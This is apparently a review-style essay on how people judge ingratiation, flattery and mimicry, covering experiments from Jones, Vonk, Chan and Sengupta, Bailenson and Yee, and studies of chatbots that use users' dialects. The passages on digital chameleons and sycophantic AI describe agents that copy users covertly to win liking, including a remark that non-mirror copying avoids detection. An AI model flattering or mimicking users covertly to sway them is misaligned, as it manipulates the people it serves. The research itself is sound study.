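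Walker and colleagues doubt that the essay readers made a mistake. Complete discounting is right only if the pressure leaves people no choice, and it rarely does. When Michael Morris and Richard Larrick repeated the Castro experiment in 1995, their participants assumed that about 85 per cent of people would write the essay they were told to write. In an earlier study by Sherman, only about 67 per cent of students complied when told to support a controversial school policy. If 95 per cent of well-meaning employees followed the Catalan rule but only 67 per cent of indifferent ones did, the waiter should put the probability that the customer is well-meaning at 0.59 instead of 0.50.

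To allow for degrees of pressure, Walker and colleagues add a number for disposition, d, to a number for the situation, s:

log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

Here a is the probability of the act. With no pressure (s = 0), a museum visitor whose generosity is 1 donates 73 per cent of the time. An attendant whose presence raises s to 1.5 increases this to 92 per cent. Suppose that visitors' generosity averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1. By this calculation, an observer who sees a donation without pressure should estimate the donor's generosity at 0.39. If she donated even though the jar was missing, the estimate is 0.75. If she donated after the attendant pleaded that the museum might have to close, it is 0.08, only slightly above average.

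Their model also accounts for a case in which compliance does count against someone. In a 1971 study, Jones and colleagues gave readers essays that argued their side weakly. If the writer had been assigned that side, readers concluded that he opposed it. Walker and colleagues compare this to a lukewarm letter of recommendation. The referee felt obliged to write something, so the letter's warmth is the only evidence of what she thinks. Similarly, an employee who is required to speak Catalan and does so grudgingly may leave a worse impression than the rule alone would explain. Her colleagues are under the same pressure, but grudging compliance is more likely from someone who dislikes the task.

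This defence of ordinary reasoning is plausible but not conclusive. Walker and colleagues showed that their model produces the same general pattern as people's judgments, but they did not fit it to the exact ratings. They concede that two errors could also produce the pattern if observers believed the pressure was irresistible and then failed to discount for it, though they consider this explanation less economical. *Correspondence Bias*, a later study with nearly the same title as Gilbert and Malone's, found that making information about the situation easier to process improved the judgments of those most prone to the bias. This suggests that at least some people neglect circumstances they would consider if doing so took less effort.

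### When the listener suspects a motive

Observers don't always discount one cause when they learn of another possible one. In Fischhoff and Shaklee's *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* (1977), telling people that a second possible cause was present did not change how likely they thought it was that the first had played a part. They lowered their estimate only when they learned that the second had definitely had an influence. This suggests that a listener who knows a speaker could benefit from his favour may still take her agreement at face value until he learns that the benefit influenced her.

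Observers also seem to treat a wish to please differently from a constraint. *Moral judgments and intuitions about freedom* describes a study that Glenn Reeder and John Spores published in 1983, in which a man and his date come across a box of charitable donations in a pizza parlour. She asks him to give money in one version and to steal the donations in the other, and he does as she asks in both. Participants gave him little moral credit for donating but thought him bad for stealing. If they had treated her request as pressure, they should have excused the theft to some extent, just as the French Canadian listeners were more forgiving of a speaker who had to use English. Reeder's explanation is that they thought the man was trying to win his date's favour, which is a poor reason to donate and no excuse for stealing.

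Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller tested suspicion more directly in three studies. Participants who learned that someone had been instructed to behave as he did showed the usual correspondence bias. Participants resisted the bias when they had grounds to suspect that he was trying to ingratiate himself (in the first study) or avoid an unwelcome job (in the second). The third study ruled out the explanation that suspicious people simply refuse to draw conclusions about character.

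This is odd under the probability rule. An order usually explains an act at least as well as a wish to please does, so participants should have discounted at least as much for the instruction. One possible explanation is that people under orders can comply half-heartedly, while an ingratiator has every reason to sound sincere. *Suspicion and Dispositional Inference* (Hilton et al., 1993) offers evidence for a simpler one, that suspicion makes people think harder. Participants who suspected a hidden motive appeared to analyse the behaviour more actively and carefully than those who didn't. An instruction can settle why someone acted, whereas a possible ulterior motive leaves the observer with rival explanations to compare.

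In these studies, suspicion stopped participants from inferring an attitude or trait from the behaviour. Such suspicion is a reason to withhold judgment, which corresponds to a ratio near 1. The finding is not evidence that participants liked the person less than someone who had never tried to please anybody.

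## When agreement and praise are read as ingratiation

Fein, Hilton and Miller found that people who suspect a speaker of an ulterior motive hesitate to conclude that he means what he says. Research on ingratiation deals more directly with whether they also like him less. Most of this research concerns praise and agreement, so it is closer to opinion convergence than the Canadian experiments on language are.

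### Jones's account of ingratiation

Edward Jones, who developed correspondent inference theory with Keith Davis, wrote an early and influential book on the subject, *Ingratiation* (1964). Roos Vonk's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Ingratiation*, defines the behaviour by its motive. Helping a friend study is ingratiation if you do it because you hope to borrow his car, but not if you only want to help him.

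Vonk's examples of ingratiation include asking questions, doing favours, showing loyalty, smiling, paying compliments and talking about things in common. Agreement is another example. *Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) lists "opinion conformity" with favours and flattery as ways subordinates gain a leader's goodwill. It defines flattery as praise, accurate or not, that someone uses to win liking for personal gain. Flattery is usually overt and often exaggerated, as Du and colleagues point out, while ingratiation can be as subtle as visible support in a meeting. A skilled ingratiator may even endorse a view before the other person has finished stating it.

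Jones thought people usually ingratiated themselves to get something practical, such as a date, a loan, a raise or a good grade. But a self-interested motive isn't always shameful. Vonk describes how enslaved people in America acted subserviently and agreed with white authority figures to get lighter work, hoping their masters would eventually watch them less closely and they could escape. People also hold back criticism to keep relations smooth, for example when a colleague has a terrible new haircut.

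People usually want things from those with more power or status, so ingratiation typically involves a junior person flattering a senior one. The flatterer's main difficulty is that observers recognise this very easily, because the flatterer depends on the senior person and so may have an ulterior motive. An employee benefits most from her manager's liking just before he decides on her pay, which is also when her compliments are least convincing.

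Researchers call this the ingratiator's dilemma. *Psyched-up to Suck-up* (2016), a study of recommendations for company boards, describes it in terms of status. People of relatively high status are the most attractive to influence, but they tend to be the hardest to ingratiate oneself with. The study proposes that directors can get around this problem by managing their own thoughts before they meet a high-status colleague. A director who has first thought of reasons to like the colleague may have less insincerity to hide.

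### How dependence changes the value of praise

The probability rule shows how dependence can turn praise from an advantage into a disadvantage. Suppose again, with invented figures, that well-meaning people praise a listener half the time, people who want a favour nine times in ten, and indifferent people one time in ten. Before hearing any praise, the listener always gives goodwill a probability of 0.5. He varies only how he splits the other 0.5 between indifference and wanting a favour.

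| Speaker | P(indifferent) | P(wants a favour) | Goodwill if she praises him | Goodwill if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague in another department | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Someone who reports to him | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Someone whose pay he is about to decide | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.74 |

All three speakers may say the same words, but praise helps the colleague and hurts the employee who is waiting for a decision on her pay. With these rates, praise starts to count against a speaker once the listener thinks more than half of the speakers without goodwill want something from him.

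This result holds only if the listener thinks about dependence at all. It also assumes that he cares only about motive, but a manager may simply prefer people who praise him.

Too much approval creates a similar problem even without dependence. In *Exchange and Power in Social Life* (1964), the sociologist Peter Blau described a dilemma of approval, in which people support others by expressing approval but reduce its value by expressing it freely. He added that we value approval more from people we respect, and that we respect people less when they approve of everything. An ingratiator who praises every idea therefore makes each compliment less informative.

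### Judging the ingratiator from outside

Jones had published research on these questions with Kenneth Gergen and R. G. Jones a year before his book appeared (Jones, Jones and Gergen, 1963). One paper covered the tactics of leaders and subordinates in a status hierarchy. Another, *Some conditions affecting the evaluation of a conformist*, examined how people judge someone who adopts another person's opinions. The dilemma implies that a dependent conformist should earn less approval than an independent one for the same agreement. *Evaluation of an ingratiator by target persons and bystanders* (Jones, Stires and colleagues, 1968) considered both the ingratiator's target and people who only witness the exchange.

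Thirty years later, Vonk studied observers' reactions to people who treat superiors and subordinates differently, as a man does when he is charming to his director and rude to the cleaners. In the first two experiments in *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998), participants judged someone who was likeable toward superiors and dislikeable toward subordinates as extremely dislikeable and "slimy". Later experiments tested several explanations, and Vonk found that likeable behaviour toward superiors makes observers suspect ulterior motives.

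If observers saw only the man's charm towards the director, they could put it down to a pleasant character. His rudeness to the cleaners makes that unlikely, and the obvious difference is that the director can do something for him. In Jones and Davis's terms, winning the director's favour is an effect that charming the cleaners would not have had. The charm is now evidence of calculation, and observers may hold both the rudeness and the calculation against him.

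Because the man is pleasant to the director and rude to the cleaners, it is hard to say how much of the dislike is an ingratiation penalty. Most people would dislike his rudeness however he treated the director. To measure the penalty alone, we would compare him with someone equally rude to the cleaners who made no effort with the director. Participants might prefer the second man for at least being consistent, or the first for being pleasant to somebody.

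*Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (Vonk, 1999) describes an experiment in which 129 participants judged how favourable they found 20 behaviours, directed at either the actor's superiors or his subordinates. They rated likeable behaviours more moderately when the actor directed them at superiors.

Observers who rate a likeable act more moderately are giving the person less credit for it, much as French Canadian listeners responded more coolly to a speaker they thought was under pressure to speak French. The lower rating alone doesn't show that they preferred someone who had ignored his superiors. Observers therefore seem to routinely discount friendliness toward powerful people, and to dislike the person strongly when they have further evidence that he is friendly only when it benefits him.

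### Why the person flattered is slower to object

The target of ingratiation tends to judge it more kindly than bystanders do. Jones called one result the "autistic conspiracy", using "autistic" in an older sense that suggests wishful self-absorption. The ingratiator wants something and the target is happy to hear praise. Neither is fully aware of these motives or has much reason to examine the conversation more critically. According to Vonk's entry, many people ingratiate themselves without realising it, so the ingratiator may leave thinking that the two of them simply get along.

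Vonk's *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002) examined how people judge someone who flatters them. Rogers and colleagues conclude from it that flattered people judge the flatterer favourably because they want to believe the good things they hear about themselves. They also conclude that observers, who don't get the pleasure of being flattered, are more likely to attribute the flattery to cynical motives. Flattered people also find the flatterer more credible, so flattery may make the flatterer more influential as well as better liked.

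Rogers and colleagues also note that norms of reciprocity make it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of you, and that people may feel indebted for a compliment and treat the flatterer favourably in return. Refusing a flatterer's request is immediately awkward, whereas the harm from agreeing, such as criticism from colleagues, is uncertain and comes later.

Targets may also have a reason to believe praise that doesn't involve vanity when they hear it. Most people have a fairly positive view of themselves, so praise sounds accurate to them. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that his talk was good, and a colleague in the audience thinks there is a 50 per cent chance. Both assume that sincere people praise a good talk 80 per cent of the time and a poor one 10 per cent of the time, and that flatterers praise any talk 95 per cent of the time. The manager expects a sincere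 person to praise his talk 73 per cent of the time, but the colleague expects it only 45 per cent of the time.

If each starts with a 0.5 probability that the speaker is sincere, praise lowers the manager's estimate to 0.43 and the colleague's to 0.32. Both reason correctly from what they believe, and they disagree about the speaker because they disagree about the talk. But even the manager becomes slightly more suspicious, so his high opinion of the talk can explain a gap between targets and observers, but not why a flattered person would end up liking the flatterer more. Explaining that requires the pleasure of praise or some other benefit.

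The broadest evidence on the average effect of ingratiation comes from Gordon's *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (1996), a meta-analysis that combined experiments on how ingratiation affects the judgments of its targets and of observers. It found a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly stronger positive effect on liking. Ingratiation therefore helps on average, and any penalty must be confined to particular circumstances.

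Compliments plausibly affect how much a manager likes an employee more than how he rates her work. He can judge her work by sales figures, missed deadlines or finished reports, which limit how much a compliment can sway him. But the compliment itself is much of the evidence he uses to decide how much he likes her.

Gordon also found that the effects depended on the tactic, on how transparent the ingratiation seemed, and on whether the person judging was the target or an observer. A particular employee therefore can't rely on the average effect to decide whether to compliment her manager. Transparency also depends partly on the perceiver. A target who enjoys a compliment may miss a motive that is obvious to everyone else, so the effects of transparency and of being the target are not wholly separate.

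### Persuasion knowledge and mental capacity

Consumer researchers offered a different explanation for the gap, based on attention. In 1994 Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the idea of persuasion knowledge, which is what people have learned about how and why others try to persuade them. A shopper who knows that salespeople earn commission has some of this knowledge, but it protects her only if she thinks of it while the salesperson is praising how a jacket looks on her.

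Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani tested this in 2000. They argued that inferring an ulterior motive takes mental effort, and that the target of a sales pitch has less attention to spare than an observer. A shopper has to look in the mirror, consider the price and reply to the salesperson, while a friend waiting nearby only has to listen.

When an ulterior motive came to mind easily, both busy targets and unoccupied observers used their persuasion knowledge to judge the salesperson. When the motive was less obvious, busy targets used this knowledge less and thought the salesperson more sincere than observers did. Suspicious thoughts statistically accounted for these differences in perceived sincerity, according to *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, a reader's summary. Reminding busy targets of persuasion motives in a context unrelated to the sale also made them more likely to use their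 persuasion knowledge.

This account and Vonk's differ on what would remove the gap between targets and observers. If targets accept flattery because they are busy, they should become as sceptical as observers once they have time to think or something reminds them of the motive. If they accept it because they enjoy it, more time might help them justify the praise to themselves. Both explanations could apply to the same shopper, who may be too busy to question a compliment and also not want to.

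Shoppers may not need to see a motive to become suspicious. Peter Darke, a marketing researcher, told Florida State University (2007) that consumers react negatively by default to what they perceive as manipulation. Even when a salesperson has no obvious reason to flatter, such as a sale to make, Darke said, "we are programmed to assume the worst". This seems to conflict with Campbell and Kirmani's finding that targets were trusting, but shops may be a special case. Customers have met many salespeople with something to sell, so the role alone may bring the motive to mind.

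Darke and Robin Ritchie also found that deceptive advertising makes people distrust later advertising, even from other sources. In the probability calculation, experience with one deceptive persuader lowers the prior probability of goodwill for the next. Customers who have been flattered by other salespeople may therefore distrust one who sincerely admires a jacket. This distrust may not extend to a colleague or a friend, whose role doesn't imply that they are selling anything.

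### Flattery that the listener sees through

The strongest challenge to the idea that listeners generally penalize ingratiation comes from research on obviously insincere flattery. In *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010), Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta gave people a store leaflet that complimented its readers. The store plainly wanted their business and gave everyone the same leaflet, knowing nothing about them, so readers had good reason to dismiss the praise.

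The researchers distinguished between an explicit attitude, which is a person's considered evaluation, and an implicit attitude, which is the quick, automatic reaction that comes first. They wanted to know whether the first reaction persists after a person forms a considered evaluation. Medical Economics reports that 55 students took part in the research it describes. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2010), some participants had five seconds to respond, while others had as long as they liked. Those who had to answer quickly rated both the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more positively.

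People who answer in a hurry on the five-second test may not yet have thought about the store's motive, as Campbell and Kirmani would predict for anyone with little mental capacity to spare. If so, the test on its own shows how people judge before they discount the compliments, but gives little evidence of whether the compliments still have any effect afterwards.

In a second experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the store that had flattered them and one for a store whose leaflet had contained no flattery. Some chose at once, while their considered view was still fresh, and others chose three days later. Neuroscience Marketing's *Flattery Will Get You Somewhere* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the implicit reaction may be more influential over time than the corrected judgment and may better withstand an attack on the attitude. People had seen through the compliments,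 but their favourable reaction survived and affected what they did later. The American Marketing Association, which published the paper, describes the two attitudes as coexisting.

One of the coupons came from a store that had flattered nobody, so participants' choices could show whether the other store was penalised for ingratiation. Among participants who had time to forget their objections, the favourable reaction to the flattery gave the store that had flattered them an advantage, even though they had recognised its motive.

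Chan and Sengupta's evidence suggests that a compliment people don't believe can still have a lasting effect because people need to feel good about themselves. The effect was stronger in students who had first criticised themselves and weaker in those who had affirmed their own worth. If it came only from mental overload, their self-esteem should have mattered little. This result fits Vonk's explanation better than Campbell and Kirmani's, although neither explanation rules out the other.

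Fifty-five students is a small sample to divide between conditions, and their choice of coupon had no real consequences. The flattery also came from a department store, which nobody expects to be loyal, whereas someone who discovers that a friend has flattered her for money may feel betrayed. So the finding that obvious flattery still works may not extend to people whose goodwill the listener had counted on. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, nonetheless cite Chan and Sengupta's work as a reason to expect that warnings about a flattering chatbot may have little effect.

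### Envy among onlookers

Observers can dislike a flatterer even when they see nothing wrong with her motive. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who saw someone else receive a seemingly sincere compliment. Earlier work implied that these observers would not judge the flatterer negatively. Chan and Sengupta proposed that observers' considered attitudes may well be positive, but that observers also spontaneously compare themselves with the person being complimented, which can make their first reaction more negative.

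In HKUST (2016), observers who thought a compliment to someone else was sincere felt benign envy, which makes people want to improve themselves. Those who thought it was insincere felt malicious envy, which makes people want to harm the person they envy. Both kinds of envy led to frustration, and frustrated observers disliked both the flatterer and the person flattered. These reactions were implicit and did not appear in the observers' considered attitudes.

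A shopper who hears a salesperson tell another customer how elegant she looks would probably say, if asked, that the compliment was nice. The shopper's first reaction may still be irritation, because nobody has called her elegant. The salesperson may benefit anyway, since study participants who had watched someone receive flattery were later more willing to buy a stylish but expensive product, apparently to reduce their envy.

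Targets and observers form different opinions of a flatterer both because they judge her motive differently and because the target receives something pleasant while the observer sees someone else receive it. An experiment that measures only how much each likes the flatterer can't distinguish suspicion from envy. It would also need to ask them why they think she flattered the target, or include observers who have no reason to compare themselves with the target.

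In Chan and Sengupta's two papers, reflection has opposite effects on targets and observers of flattery. Targets of insincere flattery react favourably at first and less favourably after reflection, while observers of apparently sincere flattery react unfavourably at first and more favourably after reflection. The rule that people see through flattery when they think harder therefore covers only the first case.

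### Where the penalty is reliable and where it is weak

Recent studies have found that observers also think less of people who reward flatterers. Rogers and colleagues ran seven studies and six supplementary ones, with 4,612 participants in all, on how people view a leader who grants a favour to someone who has flattered him. Observers often concluded that the leader had naively fallen for the flattery. They assumed that a sensible leader would be as suspicious of the flatterer as they were, so they took the favour as a sign that he had not seen through it.

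Observers judged leaders who rewarded flattery to be less competent, felt less committed to them, and thought their organisations less fair. The effect on warmth was mixed. A leader the observers did not know could seem warmer, because granting a favour is a friendly act. When they already knew the leader, they thought more about the people who had lost out by not flattering him, often including themselves.

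The seventh study examined leaders who seemed to know why they were being flattered. According to PsyPost, this reduced some of the damage, but observers still saw leaders who granted the favour as somewhat less competent. Naivety can therefore explain only part of the disapproval. Observers may also object to a leader who recognises the flatterer's motive and rewards her anyway.

These studies mostly asked participants what they would think in hypothetical scenarios. A scenario presents the compliment and the favour together, which makes the connection hard to miss. In a real office, colleagues may hear the compliment months before they learn of the promotion, and they may know of good reasons for the promotion. The studies probably show well how people judge flattery once they have recognised it, but they may overstate how often people recognise it.

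The evidence that praise is read as ingratiation is most consistent when observers can see that the speaker depends on the person she praises. Vonk's participants discounted kindness toward superiors, and found a person especially unpleasant if he was unkind to those below him. Rogers and colleagues found that people disapproved of leaders who gave in to flattery, and this held for several kinds of flattery. Excessive praise probably leads observers to judge the speaker more harshly by making her motive more obvious, as Blau's argument about indiscriminate approval suggests. However, Gordon's result on transparency doesn't separate the amount of praise from other signs of insincerity.

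Even among observers, there is better evidence that ingratiators get less credit for pleasing behaviour than that they are liked less than people who do nothing to please. Few of these studies compare the two directly. A participant who rates a compliment to the boss as only mildly likeable has discounted it, but she may still like the speaker more than a colleague who says nothing. The slime effect is the clearest case of active dislike, but it includes bad behaviour that people would dislike anyway.

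People usually like someone more for ingratiating themselves with them, and any penalty is weak. In Chan and Sengupta's experiments, a favourable reaction remained even after people had discounted the praise. People become more suspicious when an ulterior motive comes easily to mind and they have attention to spare, but the suspicion may fade while the pleasant feeling persists.

A flattered person may think less of the flatterer after watching her flatter someone else. If a manager overhears an employee giving his rival the same compliment she gave him yesterday, he learns that she doesn't reserve it for him. He loses the pleasure of being singled out and has a new reason to envy his rival. Vonk's explanation and Chan and Sengupta's both imply that his opinion of her should fall.

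## When mirroring of speech or manner is noticed

People often don't notice when someone converges with their posture, gestures or speech rate, though they rarely miss a compliment. A listener who doesn't notice the adaptation can't credit the speaker with goodwill or suspect him of wanting a favour. Experiments on mimicry show how people respond when they don't notice it, and so help show what noticing changes.

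### Mimicry that nobody notices

Bailenson and Yee (2007), in *Virtual Interpersonal Touch and Digital Chameleons*, describe an experiment by Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh (1999) in which participants liked a partner more if she mimicked them. Seventy-two students each took turns describing photographs with a researchers' assistant posing as another participant. She mirrored the posture and mannerisms of 37 students and sat in a relaxed, neutral position with the other 35. On a nine-point scale, the mirrored students rated her likeability at 6.62 on average and the others at 5.91. The mirrored students also thought the conversation had gone more smoothly.

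Only one of the 37 students noticed that the assistant was sitting the same way she was, and she thought it seemed normal. The assistants knew which students they were mirroring and might have been warmer toward them. But judges who watched recordings of 22 sessions found no difference in friendliness.

Chartrand and Bargh argue that people mimic each other because seeing someone do something makes them slightly more likely to do it too. In another of their experiments, participants copied strangers' face-rubbing and foot-shaking, even when the strangers never smiled, and none reported noticing these mannerisms. When two people behave alike, the conversation feels easier and they like each other more, although neither intended it. On this account, mimicry raises liking without anyone judging motives.

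Bailenson and Yee mention a finding by van Baaren and colleagues that people who had been mimicked became more helpful and generous toward others in general. This suggests that they had not simply concluded that the mimic was kind, since that would have given them no particular reason to be kinder to anyone else.

These results suggest that listeners like convergence by default, at least for small movements, as the 2005 version of accommodation theory implies and the 1982 version does not. The default may extend to some features of speech. Giles and colleagues describe an experiment by Buller and Aune in which a man spoke to slow and fast talkers at their own speed. These talkers found him closer and more intimate than did those whose speed he didn't match, and they were more likely to agree when he asked them to volunteer their help.

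The tendency for mimicry to increase liking is not strong, however. In a review of the evidence, Hale and Hamilton (2016) concluded that the link may be fragile and can break down in some people and in situations where mimicry may be unexpected. According to Wicher, Krumhuber and Murata (2025), attempts to replicate the benefits of mimicry have often given inconsistent results, and the effects tend to be small. Marianne LaFrance and William Ickes found that among strangers who merely shared a waiting room, those with more similar postures felt less rapport.

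### Virtual agents that copy head movements

A person who mimics someone may also like her, and she may sense that. A computer program can copy her movements without liking her or wanting anything from her. Bailenson and Yee (2005) used such a program in *Digital chameleons* to test whether mimicry would still work.

Jarrett (2005), in *Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too*, describes an experiment in which 69 students wore a virtual reality helmet that displayed the head and shoulders of a digital agent, which they knew was not a person. The agent spoke for just over three minutes about a proposed campus security policy. For half of the students, it repeated their own head movements after a four-second delay. For the others, it repeated the previous participant's head movements, so both groups saw natural human movement.

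Students rated the agent as more persuasive and more likeable when it copied them, even though the program copied every movement indiscriminately. Bailenson and Yee report in their later paper that the students it copied also looked at it more and were more likely to agree with its argument.

Eight students noticed that the agent was copying their movements. It copied only half the students, so these eight were about one in five of those who could have noticed. In 2007 Bailenson and Yee wrote that "almost none" of the participants had detected the manipulation, which makes the mimicry sound better hidden than it was. The researchers left the eight out of the analysis, so the published ratings don't show how noticing affected students' judgments. They also measured only liking and persuasion, not what motive, if any, students saw behind the agent's movements.

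In the first experiment of *Detecting digital chameleons* (Bailenson, Yee and colleagues, 2008), pairs of participants took a very simple version of the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a human from a machine. Participants could judge only by movement along a single dimension. When the computer agent mimicked them, they did significantly worse than chance at picking out the other human, apparently because they took the copying as a sign that a person was responding to them.

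The second experiment compared three ways of copying head movements. An agent can turn its head as a mirror image would, turn to its own left when the participant turns to hers, or transfer a movement to another axis, so that a nod might become a shake of the head. Participants were more likely to detect the mirror version than either of the others, perhaps because people see their own reflections daily. A designer who wanted the benefits of mimicry without detection would therefore do better to avoid mirror-image copying.

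Bailenson and Yee also extended the idea to touch. Forty-eight women and 42 men, in same-sex pairs, shook hands with a motorised joystick that recorded their hand movements. Each then felt what was supposedly the other person's handshake, but for one member of every pair the joystick replayed their own, so the partner did no copying. After the pairs had negotiated a lease on an apartment, men who had felt their own handshake liked their partner more than women who had felt theirs. The researchers had expected this because people have traditionally regarded handshaking as a male activity.

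Someone who notices an agent repeating her head movements four seconds after she makes them will probably think of less flattering explanations than friendliness. Friendly people copy each other's mannerisms without knowing it, and only loosely and intermittently. An exact and constant copy is more likely to come from someone teasing her, or from a program whose makers want to win her over. By the probability rule, noticing the copying should therefore lower her estimate of goodwill. Concern about the makers' purpose is also realistic, since Jarrett reports the researchers' own warning that people could use digital mimicry to manipulate and persuade.

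### Hearing the speech but missing the convergence

A listener can also notice how someone speaks without noticing that the speaker has adapted to her. In a 1976 British study by Giles and Bourhis, West Indian residents were trying to talk like their white neighbours, but the white residents heard only a move toward a working-class dialect that they themselves wanted to lose.

The mimicked students didn't notice they were being copied and liked their partner more. The white residents noticed the dialect but associated it with a social class rather than with themselves, so the speakers got no credit for converging. The residents compared the dialect with the speech they hoped to have, so an accurate copy of their actual speech didn't flatter them. The study measured whether listeners heard convergence and which way they thought the speakers were moving, but not what motives they inferred.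 If asked about motives, most residents would have been explaining something other than what the speakers thought they were doing.

Speakers also sometimes misjudge the speech they are adapting to. Gallois and colleagues describe work by Thakerar and others on pairs of unequal status. The higher-status partner slowed down and used a less standard accent, while the lower-status partner sped up and used a more standard one. Both believed they were converging, but each was moving toward a stereotype of the other, and by objective measures their speech grew further apart. Giles and colleagues give a similar case from Thailand, where ethnic Chinese children put Chinese features into their Thai when the interviewer looked Chinese, although she spoke standard Thai.

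### Copying a person and copying her group

The head movements and handshakes copied in Bailenson's experiments were the participants' own, whereas a dialect belongs to a group. Someone who adopts a listener's dialect therefore also implies that the listener belongs to that group, and perhaps that the speaker does too. Gallois and colleagues note that converging on an individual and converging on a group probably involve different behaviours. In an Australian experiment by Hornsey and Gallois, Australian and Chinese speakers converged either on an Australian's personal style or on typical features of Australian speech. Some listeners responded more to the personal kind and others to the group kind.

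Group convergence also goes wrong more easily because the speaker has to rely on a general idea of how the group talks. Giles and colleagues cite Platt and Weber, who described native English speakers misjudging their attempts to talk like Singaporeans and Aboriginal Australians. Speakers can also overshoot by using more of the other person's features than that person does. In an example imagined by Giles and colleagues, an old school friend teases a man for being aloof, and the man replies in an even broader dialect than the friend's to show his local loyalty. The friend could accept this as a joke between equals, but a stranger who did the same would have no shared past to support his claim to that loyalty.

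It also matters whether the adaptation fits the listener. Some nurses in homes for the elderly used baby talk with residents regardless of their abilities. Residents who could manage for themselves found it demeaning and irritating, while those with much lower abilities found it nurturing and responded well. The nurses may have meant equally well in both cases, but a capable resident had reason to think the nurse hadn't paid enough attention to see that she didn't need it.

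Effort can therefore count against someone who puts on a dialect, although it helped the French Canadian whose halting English spared his listener the work of following French. If two people already share standard English, neither needs the other's dialect to be understood, so the listener has to find another reason for the imitation, such as solidarity, mockery or salesmanship. The need for an explanation grows as the imitation becomes more conspicuous.

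### Chatbots that speak a user's dialect

Chatbots can copy the user's wording and the speech of her group. Campano and colleagues found in 2015 that users felt more engaged with an animated agent, and found its behaviour more believable, when it repeated words they had just said. Those ratings do not measure why users thought the agent was repeating them. Developers can also make a chatbot adapt its style with a simple instruction, as OpenAI did when it told GPT-4o to match the user's tone.

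In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to an agent that adopts their group's way of speaking. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English, a variety of English spoken mainly by Black Americans, and 487 speakers of queer slang, the words and phrases associated with LGBTQ+ people in the United States. They predicted that people would trust, like and rely on an agent more if it spoke as they did. Earlier research on human-like features in chatbots, and on chatbots that align their language with the user's, supported this prediction.

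Each participant used two agents, one that wrote in standard American English and one that wrote in the dialect or slang of the participant's group. The researchers varied which agent came first. With each agent, participants watched a short video, such as the film in which viewers counting basketball passes may miss a gorilla, and then answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For every question, the agent offered help, and the participant chose whether to use its response or work out the answer alone. The researchers measured reliance as the share of offers accepted.

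The researchers prepared the agents' lines in advance with GPT-4, combining a friendly opening with a moderately confident phrase. They kept only dialect lines that at least four out of five checkers recognised as belonging to the group. Because the suggestions left out the answers, participants couldn't judge an agent by whether it was right and had to rely mainly on how it spoke.

For the statistical comparisons, the researchers kept only participants who perceived that the agent was using their group's speech, 399 in the African American English group and 406 in the queer slang group. The results below therefore describe convergence that people had recognised. Bailenson and Yee, by contrast, removed the students who noticed. The numbers are effect sizes, which give the difference between the two agents in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small.

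| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | More on the standard English agent (0.12) | No significant difference (0.08) |
| Trust | Higher in the standard English agent (0.19) | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction | Higher with the standard English agent (0.20) | No significant difference |
| Frustration | Lower with the standard English agent (0.21) | Lower with the standard English agent (0.25) |
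| Sense of social presence | No significant difference | Higher with the queer slang agent (0.23) |
| Direct choice between the two | Standard English agent (0.44) | No significant difference |

The paper's abstract reports that both groups relied more on the standard English agent, but among queer slang speakers the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09). The test does support the narrower claim that these participants didn't rely more on the agent when it used queer slang. They felt more strongly that someone was there with them than they did with the standard English agent, but they trusted the slang-speaking agent no more and found it more frustrating.

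Participants who spoke African American English were less satisfied with an agent that spoke like them and accepted its help less often. The differences are small, but nearly all are in the same direction. They contradict the researchers' prediction and the idea that people like convergence by default once they recognise it.

### What participants said about the agent's reasons

Basoah and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the agent's motives. Their closest measure was trust, which they defined as a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects another party to act beneficially. A low score might mean that a participant suspected the agent's purpose or only doubted its competence. Evidence about motive comes from participants' comments explaining which agent they preferred.

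Some of these comments do read like accusations of ill will. One participant in the queer slang group thought the agent was mocking LGBT people. Another complained that it overdid the slang, saying that even people who use it don't talk that way constantly. An African American English speaker disliked the idea of AI using such language, especially if the person who programmed it wasn't Black. This participant was judging the maker as well as the agent. Others were pleased. A participant in the queer slang group enjoyed being called "diva", and an African American English speaker said the agent's answers felt more like her own way of talking.

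Suspected mockery probably does not explain most of the results. The researchers labelled only 1.4 per cent of the comments from African American English speakers as finding the agent disrespectful, and 3.4 per cent as finding it unnatural. In the queer slang group, 5.3 per cent of comments called the agent disrespectful, yet those participants showed no loss of trust. African American English speakers more often described the standard English agent as easy to understand (15.6 per cent), formal (11.6 per cent) or reliable (5.4 per cent). One said that the agent that used their dialect sounded as if it didn't know how to speak proper English. Many participants may have penalised the dialect because it seemed out of place in a question-and-answer task, or because they carried over society's prejudice against it, without considering why the agent was using it.

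Basoah and colleagues put more weight on identity. They argue that people use a group's speech partly to identify themselves as members, which a language model cannot do, so its African American English may seem to trespass on a Black cultural space. This would help explain why the two groups differed. Many people learn African American English at home as a first language, while most queer people learn queer slang, which varies a great deal by age, later in life. Because newcomers to queer slang are common, an agent that uses it may seem less of an intruder. The comments are consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because people rarely volunteer all their reasons and nobody asked them directly about the agent's reasons for speaking as it did.

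The design also made the agent's convergence unusually hard to justify. Participants had told the researchers in a questionnaire that they used the dialect or slang, but the task questions were in standard English and participants answered by choosing a button. From their point of view, the agent addressed them in their group's speech before they had used it with the agent, like a shop assistant who greets a Black customer in African American English before hearing her talk. If a chatbot picked up a dialect from the user's own messages over a long conversation, the user would have a more ordinary explanation for it and might not notice the change.

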